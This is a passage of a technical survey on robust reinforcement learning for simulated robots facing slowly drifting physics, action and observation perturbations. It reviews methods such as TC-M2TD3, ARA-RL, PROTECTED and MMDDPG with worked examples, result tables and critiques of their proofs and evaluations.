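Repeating the update leads to a single solution because the update is a contraction, meaning it always brings two different estimates closer together. Suppose two estimates differ by at most d at every pair (s, ψ). For any action and change in the physics, the reward is the same under both estimates and the average future value differs by at most d, so the discounted results differ by at most γd. Taking the minimum over b and the maximum over π cannot widen this gap, because if every option's value shifts by at most γd, so do the smallest and largest values. With γ = 0.99,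 about 230 updates reduce an initial error by a factor of ten.

Zouitine and colleagues point out that this proof doesn't require rectangularity. It would be more precise to say that the enlarged problem is already rectangular, since the attacker's choice at one pair (s, ψ) doesn't restrict its choice at any other. The enlarged state now captures the coupling over time. Grand-Clément uses a similar construction for factor models, with the factors as extra states.

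However, the optimal policy depends on ψ, so the agent has to know the current physics. If the agent sees only s, the game is partially observable, so an optimal policy based on s alone may not exist and the convergence proof no longer applies.

### A bound for hidden physics

For an agent that can't see ψ, Zouitine and colleagues prove a weaker result. Let J_R(π, t) be the policy's worst-case discounted return if the physics stopped changing at step t. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one step of drift changes the transition probabilities by at most L_P (the sum of the absolute changes) and the reward by at most L_r. Then

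|J_R(π, t₀ + t) − J_R(π, t₀)| ≤ t · [γL_P/(1 − γ)² + L_r/(1 − γ)].

The bound grows in proportion to elapsed time. Its first term accounts for how a small change in the transitions affects every later state, and its second term accounts for the direct change in rewards.

The constants are too large for the bound to be of much practical use. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of L_P is 9900, while no discounted return can exceed 100. If L_P is 0.001 and the reward function doesn't change, the bound rises by 9.9 per step, so after about ten steps it is too large to be informative.

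The difficulty is worse for simulated robots. MuJoCo is deterministic, so a given state, action and ψ lead to exactly one next state, and a slightly heavier torso leads to a slightly different one. The probability of the old next state falls from 1 to 0 and that of the new one rises from 0 to 1, so L_P is 2, its largest possible value, however small the drift. A useful bound for these robots would have to depend on how far apart the two next states are.

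### Does slow drift preserve the original solution?

Zouitine and colleagues also claim that training for slow drift need not reduce robustness to unrestricted changes. They argue that if the uncertainty set is (s, a)-rectangular, at least one solution of the time-constrained problem also solves the original robust MDP. They reason that a worst-case attacker in the rectangular problem can follow a fixed rule, and the drift bound still permits all fixed rules.

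The parametric setting drops the rectangularity assumption, so the claim wouldn't apply to the paper's own problem even if the argument were sound. The argument is also unsound, because a fixed rule doesn't imply constant physics. A fixed rule can assign a different mass to each state, in which case the mass changes as fast as the pendulum moves.

The wind-blown robot from earlier, x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t, shows the difference. Here the parameter ψ is the wind w, and we consider only policies that steer in proportion to x. If the wind can change freely, the best such policy is u = −x, which, as before, keeps the robot within 1 unit of its path. If the wind can change by at most 0.2 per step, the best is u = −1.5x, which keeps the robot within 0.8 units.

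If the wind can again change freely while the robot keeps the policy u = −1.5x, the attacker can always blow the robot back toward its path. The robot then ends up swinging between +2 and −2, twice as far as under the other policy. The attacker's rule is fixed, but it reverses the wind at every step, which violates the drift bound. This example measures the largest deviation instead of a discounted return, but the same step of the argument fails.

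Zouitine and colleagues say their experiments confirm the claim, and cite a test in which the physics change at random by up to 0.1 per step. These changes still stay within a drift bound, and they aren't chosen to produce the worst case.

### M2TD3 and domain randomization

The experiments compare two established approaches to uncertain physics, both built on TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient). Like SAC, TD3 learns from stored experience. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their value estimates to avoid overestimation. Unmodified TD3 trains only on the default physics.

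Tanabe and colleagues introduced M2TD3 in 2022 to train policies for the worst case. Its critic estimates the return from the state, the action and the physical parameters. The agent changes its policy to raise this estimate, while the algorithm searches for parameters that lower it. To avoid relying on a single guess, the algorithm keeps several candidates for the worst parameters (five in these experiments) and resets some of them during training.

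Domain randomization, which Tobin and colleagues applied to robots in 2017, trains the agent on physics drawn at random from the uncertainty set, not chosen by an attacker, and maximizes the average return. The agent can do badly in rare, difficult conditions because they contribute little to the average.

Zouitine and colleagues created TC-M2TD3 and TC-RARL by limiting the attacker's change in the physics to L per step. The agent and the attacker share a critic in TC-M2TD3 but have separate critics in TC-RARL. TC-M2TD3 differs from M2TD3 in more than the drift bound, because it replaces M2TD3's candidates and resets with a single attacker network that receives the state, the action and the current physics.

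The versions compared here choose actions from the state alone. Other versions also receive the true parameters or the previous state and action. Training takes about 16 hours on one RTX 4090 graphics card, the same as M2TD3 and two hours more than plain TD3.

### Returns under slow drift

The tests use Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and HumanoidStandup. Each robot has three uncertain parameters, which Zouitine and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. For Walker, these are ground friction (0.1 to 4.0, default 0.7) and the masses of the torso and thigh.

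With L = 0.001, a parameter needs at least 1000 steps, a whole episode, to cross its range. Relative to the range, this is 100 times slower than under the usual coupling bound of Liang and colleagues, which lets a perturbation cross its range in ten steps. The drift is still fast by real-world standards, since at 0.008 seconds per step, Walker's floor can go from slippery to extremely rough in eight seconds.

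Zouitine and colleagues trained each agent for five million steps, then froze it and trained a new drift attacker against it for another five million. The table gives the average return over ten seeds.

| Agent | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2259 | 1808 | 777 | 104,877 | 1893 | 0 |
| RARL | 4348 | 382 | 240 | 106,768 | 2388 | −0.08 |
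| M2TD3 | 5622 | 3671 | 1120 | 102,839 | 4078 | 1.00 |
| TC-RARL | 7473 | 4989 | 1475 | 108,669 | 3971 | 1.46 |
| Domain randomization | 7247 | 4986 | 1642 | 109,618 | 4380 | 1.47 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 7181 | 6516 | 2511 | 129,183 | 4964 | 2.90 |

The last column averages scores across the five robots, on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. TC-M2TD3's score of 2.90 means that, on average, it improved on TD3 by 2.9 times as much as M2TD3 did, not that its return was 2.9 times as high. The scale magnifies differences when M2TD3 barely improves on TD3. On Hopper, M2TD3 gained only 343 points over TD3, so TC-M2TD3's gain of 1734 scores above 5.

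The scaled scores for HumanoidStandup also disagree with the returns. M2TD3's return is slightly below TD3's, so the stated formula should give M2TD3 a score of −1, but the published score is 1. Without HumanoidStandup, TC-M2TD3 averages 2.62 and domain randomization averages 1.62, and their ranking stays the same.

The advantage in returns is more modest. TC-M2TD3 beats domain randomization by 53% on Hopper, 31% on HalfCheetah, 18% on HumanoidStandup and 13% on Walker, and the two are about level on Ant. TC-RARL, which also trains against a slow attacker, scores no better overall than domain randomization, which trains on random physics.

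The comparison also doesn't show how much of TC-M2TD3's lead comes from the drift bound. Its critic receives the physics parameters during training, which may help it learn, and its attacker works differently from M2TD3's. Running the same code with L = 1 would let each parameter jump across its whole range in one step, with everything else unchanged. If the resulting agent did much worse, the drift bound would explain much of the lead.

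### The drift attack is milder than constant bad physics

Zouitine and colleagues also tested each agent on physics that stay constant during an episode. They divided the three parameter ranges into a grid of 1000 combinations, ran five episodes at each, and recorded the average over the grid and the worst result. The table lists these figures beside the returns under drift attack.

| Robot | M2TD3: grid average | M2TD3: drift attack | M2TD3: grid worst | TC-M2TD3: grid average | TC-M2TD3: drift attack | TC-M2TD3: grid worst |
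|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5577 | 5622 | 2323 | 7367 | 7181 | −271 |
| HalfCheetah | 4001 | 3671 | 2032 | 8468 | 6516 | 3287 |
| Hopper | 1193 | 1120 | 274 | 2757 | 2511 | 333 |
| HumanoidStandup | 109,598 | 102,839 | 71,901 | 130,305 | 129,183 | 73,428 |
| Walker | 4311 | 4078 | 2214 | 5071 | 4964 | 2604 |

In most cases the learned drift attack lowers the return only slightly below the average for constant physics, while the worst constant physics lower it far more. Constant physics satisfy every drift bound, so an attacker that could choose the physics at the start of the episode could pick the worst point on the grid and stay there. The TC-M2TD3 agent's return on Ant would then be −271 instead of 7181.

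The starting point probably explains the gap. In their tests with preset changes, Zouitine and colleagues start each episode from randomly drawn physics parameters. If they did the same here, the attacker would rarely start near the worst conditions. If those conditions lie at a corner of the parameter range, reaching them from a random start at L = 0.001 takes at least 750 steps on average, three quarters of the episode. The figures under drift attack would then be closer to an average over starting conditions than to a worst case. This would also explain why domain randomization does so well, since it trains for the average.

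Under the worst constant physics, TC-M2TD3's overall scaled score is 1.02, practically the same as M2TD3's 1, while domain randomization scores 0.52. On Ant, however, TC-M2TD3 scores only −0.06. In its worst conditions there, it does no better than plain TD3, while M2TD3 still gets a reward of 2323. TC-M2TD3 does clearly better than M2TD3 on HalfCheetah, but its leads on HumanoidStandup and Walker are small compared with the variation between seeds.

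Ant's parameter ranges are unusually wide. One front leg has a default mass of 0.04, and the tests let it rise to 3.0, 75 times as heavy. M2TD3 searches for such extremes during training, which lowers its return on Ant in ordinary conditions. The adversary in TC-M2TD3 can only change the parameters slowly, so it may seldom reach them. The better choice for Ant therefore depends on whether the robot will ever have to walk with a leg that heavy.

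### Did the attackers find the worst drift?

Zouitine and colleagues checked whether weak attackers had made their agents look more robust than they were. They plotted each agent's return while the attacker trained against it. On all five robots the return fell quickly and then leveled off, although the curve for HumanoidStandup was more erratic. They concluded that the attackers had converged.

A flat curve shows that the attacker had stopped improving by the end of training, but not that it had found the worst drift, because learning can also settle on a weaker attack. All the attackers here used TD3, and Zouitine and colleagues also built their agents on it, so the earlier caution about relying on a single training algorithm applies here too.

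They also tested agents with random parameter changes instead of a learned attacker, and raised the drift bound to 0.1. This is 100 times the value used in training and lets a parameter cross its range in ten steps. On Hopper, TC-M2TD3 scored 2157, domain randomization 1416 and M2TD3 1018. Plain TD3 scored 1944, compared with 777 under slow learned drift. Fast random changes seem to be easier for an unprotected agent, perhaps because no bad setting lasts long.

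In four more tests, the parameters followed a cosine, linear, exponential or logarithmic schedule. Without access to the true parameters, at least one of the drift-trained agents beat every other method on all five robots under the cosine, exponential and logarithmic schedules. Under the linear schedule and the random changes, this held on four of the five.

These results show that the agents can cope with faster changes than those in training, as long as the changes don't respond to the robot's behavior. A learned attacker with L = 0.1 would be a harder test, since it could change the floor's friction in time with Walker's stride.

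## Agents that infer the current disturbance

The drift-trained agents compared so far choose each action from the current state alone. When the disturbance changes slowly, an agent can also use the last few steps to estimate the disturbance and counter it, because it will be nearly the same at the next step. A limit on how fast the disturbance changes therefore helps the defender as well as restricting the attacker.

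### Recovering a push from the robot's motion

Suppose the gently steered robot adds a correction c_t to its usual steering:

x_{t+1} = 0.95x_t + c_t + w_t.

After each step the agent knows both positions and its own correction, so it can solve for the push it has just received:

w_t = x_{t+1} − 0.95x_t − c_t.

The agent then sets its next correction to −w_t, which leaves only the change in the wind, w_{t+1} − w_t. Under a coupling bound of 0.2, this remainder never exceeds 0.2, even when the wind blows at full strength.

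| Pushes | Largest drift without the correction | Largest drift with it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating between +1 and −1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Strongest with changes of at most 0.2 | 20 | 1.6 |
| Strongest without coupling | 20 | 2 |

The figure of 1.6 comes from a wind that swings from −1 to +1 in ten steps, leaving a remainder of 0.2 at each step, and these ten remainders add up. The correction helps even if the wind can reverse in one step, because steady pushes harm this gentle policy so much. The policy that cancels its whole drift at every step had less to gain, and predicting the wind made it perform worse when the wind could reverse in one step.

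The correction needs a fairly accurate model of the robot, some spare motor power and good sensors. If each position reading can be wrong by up to 0.5, the estimated push can be wrong by up to 1, as much as the strongest wind. Averaging the estimates over the last n steps reduces this error to 1/n, because the errors in the intermediate readings cancel. But the average includes older winds, and if the wind can change by up to 0.2 per step, the current wind can differ from the average by 0.1(n + 1). The worst-case total error is smallest at n = 3, where it is 0.73. When the disturbance changes more slowly, the agent can use a longer history. If the wind can change by only 0.02 per step, for example, averaging over ten steps gives an estimate within 0.21 of the current wind.

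### Physics that the agent sees, infers or ignores

Zouitine and colleagues trained three versions of their time-constrained agents. The Oracle version receives the state and the true physical parameters ψ. The Stacked version receives the previous state and action in place of ψ, so it has a chance to infer ψ as the drifting robot infers the wind. The vanilla version, already compared, receives only the state.

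One time step was enough to recover the wind because the wind was the only unknown. In Walker, a time step may give no information about the floor's friction if neither foot is touching the floor. The table shows how the three versions of TC-M2TD3 performed under the slow learned drift.

| Robot | Vanilla | Stacked | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 7181 | 6502 | 7268 |
| HalfCheetah | 6516 | 6377 | 7507 |
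| Hopper | 2511 | 3047 | 3386 |
| HumanoidStandup | 129,183 | 85,524 | 114,411 |
| Walker | 4964 | 5724 | 5344 |

With HumanoidStandup excluded because its scaled scores are unreliable, agents with more information score higher on average. On the scale where plain TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, the averages over the other four robots are 2.62 for vanilla, 2.98 for Stacked and 3.41 for Oracle. Including HumanoidStandup changes these to 2.90, 2.10 and 3.07, which puts Stacked below vanilla. The TC-RARL agents improve with more information even when all five robots are included, averaging 1.46 for vanilla, 1.78 for Stacked and 2.54 for Oracle.

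A policy can always ignore extra inputs, so the best possible Stacked policy is at least as good as the best vanilla one. The low return on HumanoidStandup must therefore come from training. The Stacked agent also did about a third worse there when the physics stayed constant. Its longer input may have made learning harder, although the Stacked version of TC-RARL did not have this problem on the same robot.

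There is still little evidence that inferring the physics from one step helps. The Stacked version of TC-M2TD3 scores 21% higher than the vanilla version on Hopper and 15% higher on Walker, but 9% lower on Ant and about the same on HalfCheetah. If we exclude Hopper as well as HumanoidStandup, the scaled averages are nearly equal, at 1.81 and 1.77.

Zouitine and colleagues also gave the true physics parameters to ordinary M2TD3 and RARL agents, which are trained with values that can change completely from one step to the next. Knowing the current values should therefore help them little. The next table shows average scaled scores under slow drift, again without HumanoidStandup.

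| Agent | State only | State and true parameters |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.62 | 3.41 |
| RARL | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| TC-RARL | 1.51 | 3.12 |

The drift-trained agents gained much more from the parameters, as expected from the argument. However, most of the difference in gains between the two M2TD3 agents comes from the Hopper robot. Without Hopper, the gains are 0.12 for M2TD3 and 0.18 for TC-M2TD3, while the difference between the two RARL agents remains.

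The value of the extra information may also depend on how the physics change. When Hopper's parameters changed at random, up to 100 times faster than in training, the Stacked agent's lead over vanilla disappeared and the Oracle agent's lead fell from 35% to 10%. Under a smooth cosine schedule, Stacked led by 23% and Oracle by 38%. These results are consistent with the idea that inference works best when disturbances change smoothly, but they come from only one robot.

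With a drift bound of 0.001, a parameter moves by at most a tenth of its range in 100 steps. An agent could therefore combine evidence from many steps, but the Stacked version uses only one. All three versions also need the value of ψ during training, which a simulator provides but a real robot usually doesn't. Zouitine and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation.

### ARA-RL: a detector for perturbed actions

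*Active Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Under Temporally Coupled Perturbations* (2025), published in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*, presents ARA-RL, a method that gives the agent a diagnostic module to detect perturbations in environments it has not met before. The agent and an attacker train against each other, and the attacker changes the agent's actions at a bounded rate. The paper gives shifting wind speeds and ocean currents as examples of such disturbances.

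This design is well suited to attacks on actions because the agent's sensor readings stay accurate. An agent with a good model of its body can infer the disturbance by comparing the motion it expected from its commands with the motion that followed, as the drifting robot does to infer the wind.

According to the abstract, ARA-RL is significantly robust to coupled perturbations and outperforms other methods on several continuous control tasks. The abstract does not name the tasks or the other methods, report returns, or explain how the module works. The module might estimate the perturbation's size and direction, or it might only signal that an attack is under way. The agent would need the estimate to cancel the perturbation.

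The word "active" also leaves open whether the agent only watches its own motion or chooses some actions to learn more, as a person tests an icy path with one foot. Such probing reduces reward in the short term but could reveal quantities, such as friction, that ordinary walking does not.

ARA-RL is the clearest example here of a defense designed to detect coupled perturbations and tested against them. Showing that the detector causes the improvement would require training the same agent against the same attacker without it. A comparison with an ordinary recurrent policy would be just as useful, since such a policy might learn to detect the perturbation by itself.

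### When the readings themselves are false

Estimation is harder when the attacker falsifies observations, because the agent then has to detect the attack with the sensors under attack. Let y_t = x_t + p_t be the reading of the robot's position, and let u_t be all of the agent's steering. The movement that the steering doesn't explain is

y_{t+1} − y_t − u_t = w_t + (p_{t+1} − p_t).

The agent sees only the sum, so it cannot tell a real push from a change in its sensor error. A constant error leaves no trace. If the reading is always 1 unit too high and there is no wind, the gentle policy steers until the reading is zero, and the robot settles 1 unit to the side of its path. An unstable body gives more clues, because a torso that leans further than its sensor shows also tips over faster than expected, although a real push could cause the same motion.

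The coupling bound makes the attack harder to notice, because a sudden jump in a reading would stand out while a slow change can pass for a light wind. But it also limits how much of an apparent movement can be false. Suppose ε = 0.05 and ε̄ = 0.01, and the reading moves 0.03 further than the steering explains. At least 0.02 of this must be real movement, whereas without the coupling bound all of it could be false.

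**Beliefs about the true state.** A belief-based defense tracks which true states fit everything the agent has seen and how likely each one is. Suppose there is no wind and the reading has gradually risen by 0.06 more than the steering explains. Since the error must stay between −0.05 and 0.05, it started at −0.01 or lower and is now at least 0.01. The agent therefore knows that its reading is too high, which it could not have learned from any single reading. It can work out the error's exact size if the attacker moves the error all the way from −0.05 to 0.05, but learns nothing about it if the attacker keeps it constant.

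The memory-based policy in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 grid world is a small example of this approach. They computed it with SARSOP, a standard solver that plans over beliefs in partially observable problems. Because the grid world contained no neural networks, the memoryless policy's failure could not come from a network overreacting to small changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy itself can be at fault. The 2020 remedy of penalizing sharp changes in the network's output doesn't directly correct that kind of weakness.

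The solver planned against one known attacker. If the attacker changed its rule, the agent could act on wrong beliefs. The attacker was also free to shift the reading to any neighboring cell at every step, so the example does not test coupling. Against a coupled attacker, the agent would need beliefs about the current perturbation as well as the state, and calculating these exactly would be infeasible for Walker2d.

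**Recurrent policies.** A recurrent network avoids the calculation because it learns during training what to remember. In experiments on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found that recurrent policies withstood attacks better than policies without memory, but those attacks had no coupling bound.

GRAD's agents are recurrent and faced temporally coupled attacks, but their returns don't show how much the memory contributed. Training GRAD without it would measure this. What a recurrent network learns probably depends on the attackers used in training. Training against only abrupt perturbations does little to teach the network to predict the next perturbation from the last.

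### Choosing a policy for the attacker at hand

In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduce PROTECTED, a method that adapts to the attacker without estimating the perturbation. It trains a small set of policies, then learns during deployment which one earns the highest return. The method addresses their concern that agents trained for the worst case give up return when the attack is weak or absent.

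PROTECTED draws one policy per episode, as one would with GRAD's mixture, but it updates the probabilities after each episode. All policies start out equally likely. The update uses an algorithm called EXP3, which credits the chosen policy with its return divided by the probability of having chosen it, so that rarely chosen policies are not undervalued. EXP3 then raises the probability of the policies with the most credit.

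The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between what the best stored policy would have earned over all the episodes and what the agent did earn. If an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, then with K policies the expected regret per episode after T episodes is at most

2H · √(K ln K / T).

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 0.2H, or a fifth of the highest possible return. In the experiments, the agents identified the best policy within 800 episodes, but 800 full episodes of Walker2d amount to nearly two hours of walking.

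Liu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can offer such a guarantee when the agent is compared with the best of all policies. In their proof, an attacker replaces every observation with the same meaningless one, so the agent has to find the right sequence of actions blindly. With two actions per step, there are 2^H possible sequences over H steps. They note that the result may not hold if the attacker can change observations only slightly and the physics vary smoothly.

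The stored policies therefore have to cover the likely attacks together. Training looks for a new policy and an attacker against which it beats the best stored policy by as much as possible. The most harmful attacker may be a poor choice for this search, because if every policy does badly against it, a new one can't improve much on the stored ones. In theory, the set may have to be very large. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short of the best return by at least 1/4 against some attacker. On the simulated robots, three policies were enough to beat the older defenses.

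The table shows returns under PA-AD, the strongest attack tested. The middle column shows the returns when EXP3 chooses among three agents already trained with ATLA, PA-ATLA and WocaR-RL.

| Robot | WocaR-RL alone | Choice of three older agents | PROTECTED, five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2579 | 2627 | 2896 |
| Walker2d | 2722 | 3158 | 5803 |
| HalfCheetah | 4269 | 4328 | 4411 |
| Ant | 3164 | 3246 | 4312 |

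Choosing among the older agents adds little except on Walker2d, so most of PROTECTED's advantage comes from the policies it trains. The large lead on Walker2d needs checking because a second table in the paper gives PROTECTED a median of 4239 there instead of 5803. The lower median and its standard deviation exactly match the entry for the best WocaR-RL agent, which suggests a copying error.

PROTECTED also did better when no attacker was present, with a return of 6319 on Walker2d compared with 4156 for WocaR-RL. Training took about twice as long as for the older defenses. The method needs to measure reward after deployment, which an ordinary trained policy does not. An attacker who could falsify those measurements might steer the agent toward its weakest policy.

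None of these attacks had a coupling bound. In one set of tests on Ant, Liu and colleagues switched PA-AD on and off between blocks of episodes, and PROTECTED earned more on average than two older defenses. These attacks persist from one episode to the next, but the perturbation can still reverse at every step within an episode.

PROTECTED changes policy only between episodes, so it cannot respond to a coupled perturbation that reverses within ten steps. It could still learn whether the attacks are coupled. A drifting robot that stored both policies described earlier, one that cancels only the drift and one that also cancels the last push, could choose between them based on its returns. A designer could build such a set for the simulated robots by including both coupled and uncoupled attackers in the training search.

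## Limits on the whole disturbance rather than on each step

An agent that infers a push from its own motion can use that estimate to cancel the next push only if the two are similar, which the coupling bound guarantees. A cap on the attacker's total disturbance over a window of steps or a whole episode also ties the steps together, because a large push leaves less for later, but it does not require consecutive pushes to be similar.

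Suppose the sizes of all pushes on the gently steered robot may add up to at most 10. The attacker can push once with a force of 10 or ten times with a force of 1, in any combination of directions. A coupling bound of 0.2 with a per-step budget of 1 forbids the single push of 10 but lets the attacker keep pushing with a force of 1 indefinitely. In the table, the attacker starts from a force of 0.

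| Pushes | Total size | Largest change in one step | Largest drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten pushes of 1 in the same direction | 10 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Ten pushes of 1 in alternating directions | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Grows to 1 in steps of 0.2, then stays there until step 1000 | 998 | 0.2 | 20 |

The total budget allows the first three disturbances, and the coupling bound allows only the last. The total budget also limits the drift summed over a long episode. Each unit of push adds at most 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 units to that sum, so a budget of 10 adds at most 200. The endless push keeps the robot about 20 units off its path at nearly every step, for a total of almost 20,000 over the episode.

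A policy that is robust under one kind of limit may therefore not be robust under the other. A total budget would have to be 998 to include the endless push, and that budget would also permit a single blow of 998. The designer could forbid the blow with a per-step cap of 1, but then the total budget would rule out almost nothing that the cap allows.

### A budget for a window of actions

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave an attacker on actions a budget B for each window of H steps. In its simplest form, the limit is

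‖p_t‖ + ‖p_{t+1}‖ + … + ‖p_{t+H−1}‖ ≤ B.

They called this constraint "temporally coupled" four years before Liang and colleagues used the term for a limit on changes. They also tried a version that combines the sizes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

Their look-ahead attack needs the policy's weights and a copy of the simulator. It works as follows.

1. The attacker runs the copy forward to the end of the window.
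2. At each simulated step, it computes a perturbation that makes the action worse. For a PPO agent, "worse" means less probable under the policy, on the assumption that a trained policy gives high probability to actions with high reward.
3. It shrinks the whole sequence until it fits the budget. In the simplest version, this removes the same amount from every perturbation and sets the smallest ones to zero, so the budget goes to the steps with the largest perturbations.
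4. It applies only the first perturbation, subtracts its size from B, and plans again for the remaining steps.

The budget resets to B at the end of each window, so the attacker can use all of B on the last step of one window and all of it again on the next step. Over an episode of 1000 steps with H = 5, the attacker can use 200B in total.

Lee and colleagues compared this look-ahead attack with a short-sighted one limited to B/H at each step. They tested both on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with one command for its main engine and one for its side engines, over ten episodes per attack. With B = 3 and H = 5, only the look-ahead attack lowered the PPO agent's reward. With B = 5, the short-sighted attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack's effect was severe. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened both attacks. The look-ahead attack's advantage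 on Lunar Lander shrank at larger budgets. It was also generally the stronger attack on a two-legged walker and three MuJoCo robots.

The attack also showed that the main engine mattered most. In one episode with B = 4 and H = 5, it stopped disturbing the side engines after about 270 steps and concentrated on the main engine. The lander had already touched down, but it took off again and hovered until the episode ended, burning fuel, which reduced its reward.

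Spending B/H at every step is one way to spend B, so the strongest attack under the window budget is always at least as harmful as the strongest one under the equal per-step budget. It is harder to tell how much the freedom to save up budget contributed on Lunar Lander, because only one of the two attackers looks ahead. Looking ahead helps an attacker even without a window budget. Nie and colleagues compared two attacks on actions with the same per-step budget, one that assumes the agent will be left alone after the current step and one that expects the attack to continue. On Ant, the first reduced an ordinary PPO agent's return from 2964 to 540, and the second to −114. On Walker2d, the returns under the two attacks were 2511 and 1319. Testing a look-ahead attacker limited to B/H per step on Lunar Lander would have separated the effect of looking ahead from that of saving up budget.

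The look-ahead in the pseudocode is also limited because the attacker advances its copy of the simulator with the agent's original actions. Its plan therefore ignores how an early perturbation changes later states. The attacker can choose a good moment to attack, but it cannot plan to tilt the lander now and exploit the tilt later. Replanning at every step corrects for this only after the lander has moved.

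Lee and colleagues did not train a defense or limit how fast the perturbation may change. Their results show that the timing of an attack matters, but provide no evidence about how agents perform under temporally coupled attacks.

### Disturbance energy and H-infinity control

Control engineers usually limit a disturbance by its energy, the sum of its squared sizes, ‖w₀‖² + ‖w₁‖² + …. One push of 10 has an energy of 100 and ten pushes of 1 have an energy of 10, so an energy limit restricts a single large push more than the same total push spread over many steps.

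With an energy budget of 10, a single push can move the gently steered robot by only 3.2 units, while ten equal pushes in the same direction move it by 8.0. The strongest attack moves it by 10.1, using pushes that grow by about 5% at each step and end at 0.99. Consecutive pushes differ by no more than 0.05, so this attack would also satisfy the coupling bound of 0.2. The strongest attack against the overcorrecting policy uses pushes of the same sizes but reverses direction at every step, which the coupling bound forbids.

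H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, looks for the controller that amplifies disturbances least. Let y_t be the quantity the controller should keep small, such as the robot's drift. *Taming the Adversary* measures the amplification as

sup over w ≠ 0 of (Σ ‖y_t‖²) / (Σ ‖w_t‖²),

the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy for a system that starts at rest. ("Sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds.) Textbooks usually take the square root and call it the gain. To keep the gain below a number g, the designer can set up a game in which the attacker tries to make

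Σ (‖y_t‖² − g²‖w_t‖²)

as large as possible and the controller tries to make it as small as possible. The attacker pays for every push, so it pushes only where the effect is worth the price. If the controller keeps the sum at or below zero for every disturbance, the gain is at most g.

Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in a 2005 paper, with a learned policy as the controller. According to *Taming the Adversary*, the early methods gave strong robustness on nonlinear tasks but were mostly applied to small systems, because the equations for the game's solution become intractable when the state has many dimensions. RARL later used the same game without solving these equations.

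The gain does not account for how quickly a disturbance changes. The gently steered robot and the overcorrecting one both have a gain of 20, but steady pushes produce it in the first and alternating pushes in the second, so a coupling bound of 0.2 protects only the second. The policy with the lower gain can also be the worse choice when the wind changes slowly. The policy that cancels only the current drift has a gain of 1, while the one that also cancels the last push has a gain of 2, even though in such wind it keeps the drift within 0.2.

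Engineers can correct this by weighting the disturbance. If the gain is measured against the energy of the changes w_t − w_{t−1} instead of the energy of the pushes, the ranking reverses. The policy that cancels the last push leaves a drift equal to the latest change, so its gain is 1. Against the other policy, the attacker can start a push and hold it indefinitely while only the initial change counts, so the gain has no upper limit. An energy-based method can therefore prepare an agent for slowly changing disturbances, but only if the designer builds the slowness into the weighting.

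### Dividing the cost by the size of the disturbance

*Taming the Adversary*, from March 2026, adapts the energy ratio to neural networks. Its method, minimax deep deterministic policy gradient (MMDDPG), trains an agent and an attacker on the ratio

J₁ / J₂ = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] / E[Σ γᵗ ‖w_t‖²],

where c_t is the cost at step t, such as the distance between a robot's hand and its target. The agent tries to lower the ratio and the attacker tries to raise it. The purpose is to prevent the aggressive disturbances that can make RARL unstable.

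For training, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio, which turns it into the difference ln J₁ − ln J₂. One critic estimates future cost and a second estimates future disturbance energy. The attacker strengthens the disturbance only when doing so raises the cost by a larger percentage than it raises the energy.

An attacker that maximizes this ratio may do best by hardly pushing at all. H-infinity control avoids this problem because it assumes the system starts at rest and has no output without a disturbance. But a robot arm that starts away from its target has a cost even when nobody pushes it. Suppose this cost is 10 and a disturbance of energy E adds 5E. The ratio is then 15 at E = 1 and 10.05/0.01 = 1005 at E = 0.01. A strong push can give a higher ratio than a weak one only if the cost at some point rises much faster than the energy, for example because the arm drops the object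 it is moving.

The paper assumes that the cost is positive and suggests adding a constant if it isn't, which it says preserves the game's solution. But a constant k adds k/J₂ to the ratio, which further rewards the attacker for small disturbances.

During training, the algorithm adds Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise to the outputs of both players, so the agent would face some disturbance even if the attacker did little. The agent may be learning partly from these random, time-correlated disturbances. Training it with the noise but no attacker would show how much the attacker contributes.

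The experiments use two MuJoCo robot arms: Reacher, which moves its fingertip to a target, and Pusher, which pushes an object across a table. Each method trained for 100,000 steps with ten random seeds. In the first test, a random force stayed constant throughout each episode. MMDDPG and RARL both kept costs low on Reacher. On Pusher, RARL's costs rose, while MMDDPG had the lowest average cost and the least variation. The versions of PR-MDP and NR-MDP did notably worse, especially on Pusher. The second test varied the damping of the joints and the strength of the motors, and MMDDPG again kept costs low across the range. The paper presents these comparisons in charts and doesn't include a table of returns.

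A constant force satisfies every coupling bound, including ε̄ = 0, so the first test covers one kind of slow disturbance. However, the force was random and did not respond to the arm. None of the tests used a learned attacker that could slowly turn the force toward the most harmful direction.

### Making bad trajectories more likely

Instead of limiting the size of each push, a designer can limit how far the attacker may shift the probabilities of what happens to the agent. One such limit applies to whole trajectories, the complete sequences of states and actions in an episode. If P̂(τ) is the normal probability of trajectory τ, the attacker may choose any probabilities P with

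P(τ) ≤ P̂(τ)/q for every trajectory τ.

With q = 0.1, the adversary can make any trajectory at most ten times as likely. It does the most harm by putting all the probability on the worst tenth of trajectories, so the agent's worst-case return is its average return over that tenth. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Diffusion models can generate such trajectories for training. They start from random noise and turn it into a trajectory through many small corrections, producing all the time steps together, whereas a model that predicts one step at a time can accumulate errors. An added signal can steer the corrections toward trajectories with low returns, and the agent then trains on these trajectories.

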